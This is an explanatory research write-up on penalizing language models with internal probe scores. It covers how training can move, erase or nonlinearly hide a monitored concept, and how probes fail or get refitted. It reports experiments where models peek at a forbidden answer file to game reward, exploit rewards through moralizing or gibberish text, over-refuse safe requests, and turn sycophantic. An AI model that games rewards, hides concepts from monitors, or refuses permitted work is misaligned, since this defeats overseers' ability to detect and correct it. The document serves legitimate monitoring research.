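Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. The sampling term, which contains ∇ log π, makes high-scoring responses less likely. The activation term, which contains ∇s, changes the activations that the model computes for a given response. An attached score has both terms, while a detached score has only the sampling term because training treats the score as a fixed number.

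Suppose the score is a single activation, h₁, which is 3 when the model cheats and 1 when it is honest. An overseer flags scores above 2. The sampling term makes cheating rarer, while the activation term lowers h₁ in both cases, perhaps to 0 for cheating and −2 for honesty. The overseer then flags nothing, even if the model cheats as often as before.

The activation term is more likely to damage the detector because it acts directly on what the detector reads. It specifies which change in the activations would lower the score fastest, and that change need not alter the response. The sampling term provides only one number per response, and any damage it does to the detector is a side effect of changing what the model writes. Such damage is possible because every weight update may alter activations.

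*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by Libon and colleagues, shows the effect of the activation term. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B with a penalty based on the attached score from a fixed probe. Within the first few training steps, the activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together toward the side the probe classifies as safe. The two kinds of answer were still easy to separate, but the harmful ones had crossed the probe's threshold.

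In that case, the overseer might need only a new threshold. Fel and colleagues looked at cases where the original direction itself stops working.

### Where a penalized concept can go

**The representation can move to another direction.** Suppose a model has two activations, (h₁, h₂), which are (4, 0) when a concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. The probe flags a response if h₁ is above 2, while later layers use the sum h₁ + h₂. A penalty on h₁ might lead the model to represent the concept as (0, 4) instead. The original probe would then read 0 whether or not the concept is present, but later layers would still receive 4 when it is present, so the model's behavior wouldn't change. A new probe on h₂ would detect the concept perfectly.

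Fel and colleagues prove that a feature can start moving to other directions in the first training step after its original direction is blocked. In a two-layer linear network, they block the direction that encodes an unwanted feature and continue training. If the output depended on the feature with coefficient β before the block, the first step restores about η · g² · β of that dependence, where η is the step size and g is how strongly the output reads the remaining directions. With η = 0.01 and g = 2, the network recovers about 4% of its original dependence in one step. It rebuilds the feature along the direction the output already uses for legitimate features, so blocking that direction too would damage them.

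The result applies to features that help with the training task, because removing such a feature leaves an error that training reduces by rebuilding it. If a secret plan earns no extra reward, training would not restore it for this reason. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to remove scheming, although a schemer's plan may depend on concepts that do help with the task, such as what the overseer will approve.

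**The concept can disappear from the layer.** One version of the reliance penalty multiplies the slope by the amount of the concept in the activations. In the résumé example, if h₂ is 3, the product is 5 × 3 = 15. Training can reduce this product by shrinking the weight or the activation, and shrinking the activation erases the concept. In the bird experiment, this penalty made the activations for land and water backgrounds collapse onto each other within each class of bird. The AUROC of newly fitted probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, so the layer had lost only some of the information. Preventing the penalty's gradient from reaching the activation stopped the erasure.

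**The representation can persist in a nonlinear form.** Suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. A linear probe therefore fails, but the product of the two activations is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

Fel and colleagues found something similar in the ninth layer of the vision model after equalizing the average activations for the two backgrounds. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again because the intervening layers had decoded it.

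Refitting the block frequently can encourage the network to encode the feature nonlinearly. In a small simulated network, the researchers recalculated the blocked direction at regular intervals. When the interval was 20 steps or more, the network kept rebuilding the feature in a form that a linear probe could read. When it was 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, yet the network remained about 80% accurate on a task where it could have reached only 65% without the feature. That comparison used one seed. In a similar simulation with five seeds, refitting every 20 steps also produced a nonlinear code after several hundred steps, so the results don't establish a safe interval.

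These simulations somewhat support the concern Nanda raises about regularly retrained probes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. But they are a harsh test, because they block a direction completely instead of penalizing it.

### Five levels of monitoring

When a probe stops working, an overseer needs to know whether the concept has gone or has only changed form. Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each of which keeps less of the original detector:

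| Level | What the overseer does | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reuses the original probe | A concept that the original direction still picks up |
| 2 | Fits a new linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
| 3 | Fits a nonlinear probe at the same layer | A concept stored in a nonlinear form |
| 4 | Reads a different layer | A concept that another part of the network encodes more clearly |
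| 5 | Has a separate model read the input or output | A concept visible in the text |

If the original probe fails and a new linear probe works, the concept has moved to a different direction. If only a nonlinear probe works, the concept is now encoded nonlinearly. If all three fail, that suggests training erased the concept from that layer, though a more powerful probe might still find it.

The researchers don't claim to have found every way a concept can become undetectable to a probe. Training might combine the concept with several other features at once, or spread it across layers or word positions. The fifth level also gives no information about the trained model's internals.

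### Peeking at the answer file

The best-replicated language-model experiment used Qwen3.5-9B and ran each method with three seeds. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and a file held the exact answer, but the model was told not to open it. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt and slightly less on later attempts, whether or not the model had opened the file.

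The model could also earn full reward without peeking, because the target was always the lowest number in the range. It wasn't told this but could learn it by trial and error. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of episodes in which it peeked rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero.

To discourage peeking, the researchers subtracted an internal score from the reward:

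1. They obtained a direction for forbidden file access, either by training a probe on the original model's transcripts or by comparing activations on honest and cheating solutions to other programming tasks.
2. They scored each episode by its highest reading along this direction.
3. They compared each score with the others in its group of 32 episodes. At full strength, a score two standard deviations above the group's average reduced the reward by 0.8.

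Training with an attached score, a detached score, or a score from a larger frozen model (Qwen3.6-35B) that read the same transcripts nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates. In all three cases, the trained models solved 96% to 98% of tasks honestly. Penalizing a random direction had no such effect. Screening out the episodes with peeking worked with only one of the three seeds.

The improvement carried over to chess puzzles, which weren't part of the training. Before training, the model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the number task, it opened the file in 99% of puzzles. The models trained with internal scores opened it in at most 0.4%. They solved 48% to 60% of puzzles honestly when the score came from their own activations, and 71% when it came from the frozen model.

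These are strong results for changing behavior, but the task was favorable. Honest behavior could get as much reward as cheating, so undetected peeking had no lasting advantage in training. An overseer could also have detected every peek from the model's actions.

To test whether the probe still worked, the researchers had each trained model read transcripts that the original model had written. Balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, was:

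| Score used in training | Original probe before | Original probe after 150 updates | New linear probe after 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Detached or from a frozen model | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

After training with attached scores, the original probe was almost useless, even though the model had become honest. Its balanced accuracy was 0.57, which is what a probe would score if it flagged only 14% of forbidden file accesses and no permitted ones. Some of this loss might come from a shift past the threshold, like the one Libon and colleagues saw, since balanced accuracy depends on the threshold.

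The other methods also raised the probe's average error rate from 2% to 10–13%. That may be acceptable when accesses are common and labels are available, but a monitor for rare misbehavior would produce many more false alarms.

### Harmful answers and longer training

In the peeking experiment, the reward came mostly from the task. Fel and colleagues also tried using the internal score as the whole reward, with a separate penalty to keep the model close to a reference model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed, using harmful requests as prompts. They ran each setting with only one seed.

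The researchers compared two methods. The attached method, from Libon and colleagues, penalizes a probe's score on the model's own activations and refits the probe after every update. Goodfire's preferred method gives a detached reward based on a direction in a frozen copy of the original model. An automated judge rated how harmful answers were from 0 to 1, and the researchers chose the least harmful checkpoint that remained useful and answered at least 80% of safe prompts.

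| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Other safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, attached probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen-copy reward | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, original | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, attached probe | 0.19 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen-copy reward | 0.01 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

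The frozen-copy reward reduced harmful answers more and did far less damage to the original probe, but it also made the models refuse more safe requests. The "other safe prompts" are a fairer test of over-refusal because they weren't used to choose a checkpoint. Mistral refused 33% of these, up from 9% before training. A simple alternative, DPO on preferences from a judge that read only the text, reduced Mistral's harmfulness only to 0.25. However, the model still answered 92% of safe prompts, and the original probe's AUROC was 0.86.

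A uniform shift of all the activations can't explain the attached method's effect on the probe, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. To isolate the cause, the researchers added an attached penalty to a method that had left the probe largely intact. The probe's AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. This is good evidence that the activation term degrades the probe, although the size of the effect is uncertain with only one seed per model.

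When scores were attached, harmfulness after 50 updates was still 0.53 to 0.62 with a fixed probe, but fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 with a probe refitted after every update. However, the models trained with refitted probes answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. The original probe deteriorated in both cases, while a newly fitted linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

A probe can still work after training moves the representation it reads. On Mistral, the direction that separates harmful from safe answers rotated by about 50° under the frozen-copy reward, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. After a 50° rotation, a direction still has 64% of its length along the original one, which can be enough to tell the two groups apart. Because the angle alone doesn't show whether a probe still works, developers have to test it on labeled examples.

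Longer training made the answers worse under both methods. With the frozen-copy reward, training continued to 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01 and the original probe still worked, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86. But replies to harmful requests became long moralizing speeches or strings of refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts. Using a frozen copy protected the probe from changes in the model's activations, but training could still exploit the reward by changing the text.

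The attached method also produced gibberish in long runs. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.30. The penalty also had a loophole. The researchers had excluded words with unusually large activations from it, and during training the model's activations grew until some words passed the cutoff. A low penalty was then partly due to the exclusion of those words.

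### Sycophancy that the training data doesn't show

The language-model test of reliance rules looked at sycophancy, here meaning the tendency to abandon an answer when a user objects. DPO made OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic, even though a language-model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data. Filtering the data barely helped. Penalizing the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its level before DPO and preserved the gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on related models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

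In a single run that tracked monitoring, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe separated the test replies perfectly. Those replies came from templates such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake", so they were easy to detect.

### Refitting without trusted labels

Goodfire's most reassuring result is that a new linear probe usually recovers the concept, but fitting one requires labeled examples. In the peeking experiment, Goodfire had the trained model read old transcripts, which could be labeled because they show which file was opened. In the harmfulness experiment, it used an existing dataset of labeled answers. These labels stay correct even though training changes the model's activations on the texts.

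An overseer can therefore refit a probe without labeling anything the trained model writes, as long as the concept is visible in the text. If the original probe's accuracy on the examples used for refitting drops from 0.98 to 0.57, the overseer also knows not to trust it.

This works less well for scheming. Having a trained model read a story about a scheming AI might reveal how it represents scheming by others, but it may represent its own plans differently. To fit a probe for the model's own scheming, the overseer would need examples of it scheming and examples of it behaving well for honest reasons. If the overseer labels every well-behaved response "honest", a scheming model's well-behaved responses get that label too, and refitting teaches the probe to ignore the scheming it should detect.

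Methods that need no labels don't clearly solve this, since they can settle on any prominent and consistent feature. Using old labels for deliberate lies is more practical, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found that refitting the probe on such examples made no meaningful difference. In their experiments, training had changed the wording of the lies. Goodfire's refits mostly address a different problem, in which the text stays the same but its internal representation changes.

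Training in the peeking experiment also nearly eliminated peeking, so a refitted probe had few new peeks to catch. Its accuracy on old transcripts doesn't show whether it would catch a model that had learned to misbehave undetected. The harmfulness runs with a fixed attached probe come closer to that case. The models still gave many harmful answers and the original probe had become unreliable, but a new probe could recognize harm in labeled answers. However, anyone reading those answers could have seen the harm without a probe.
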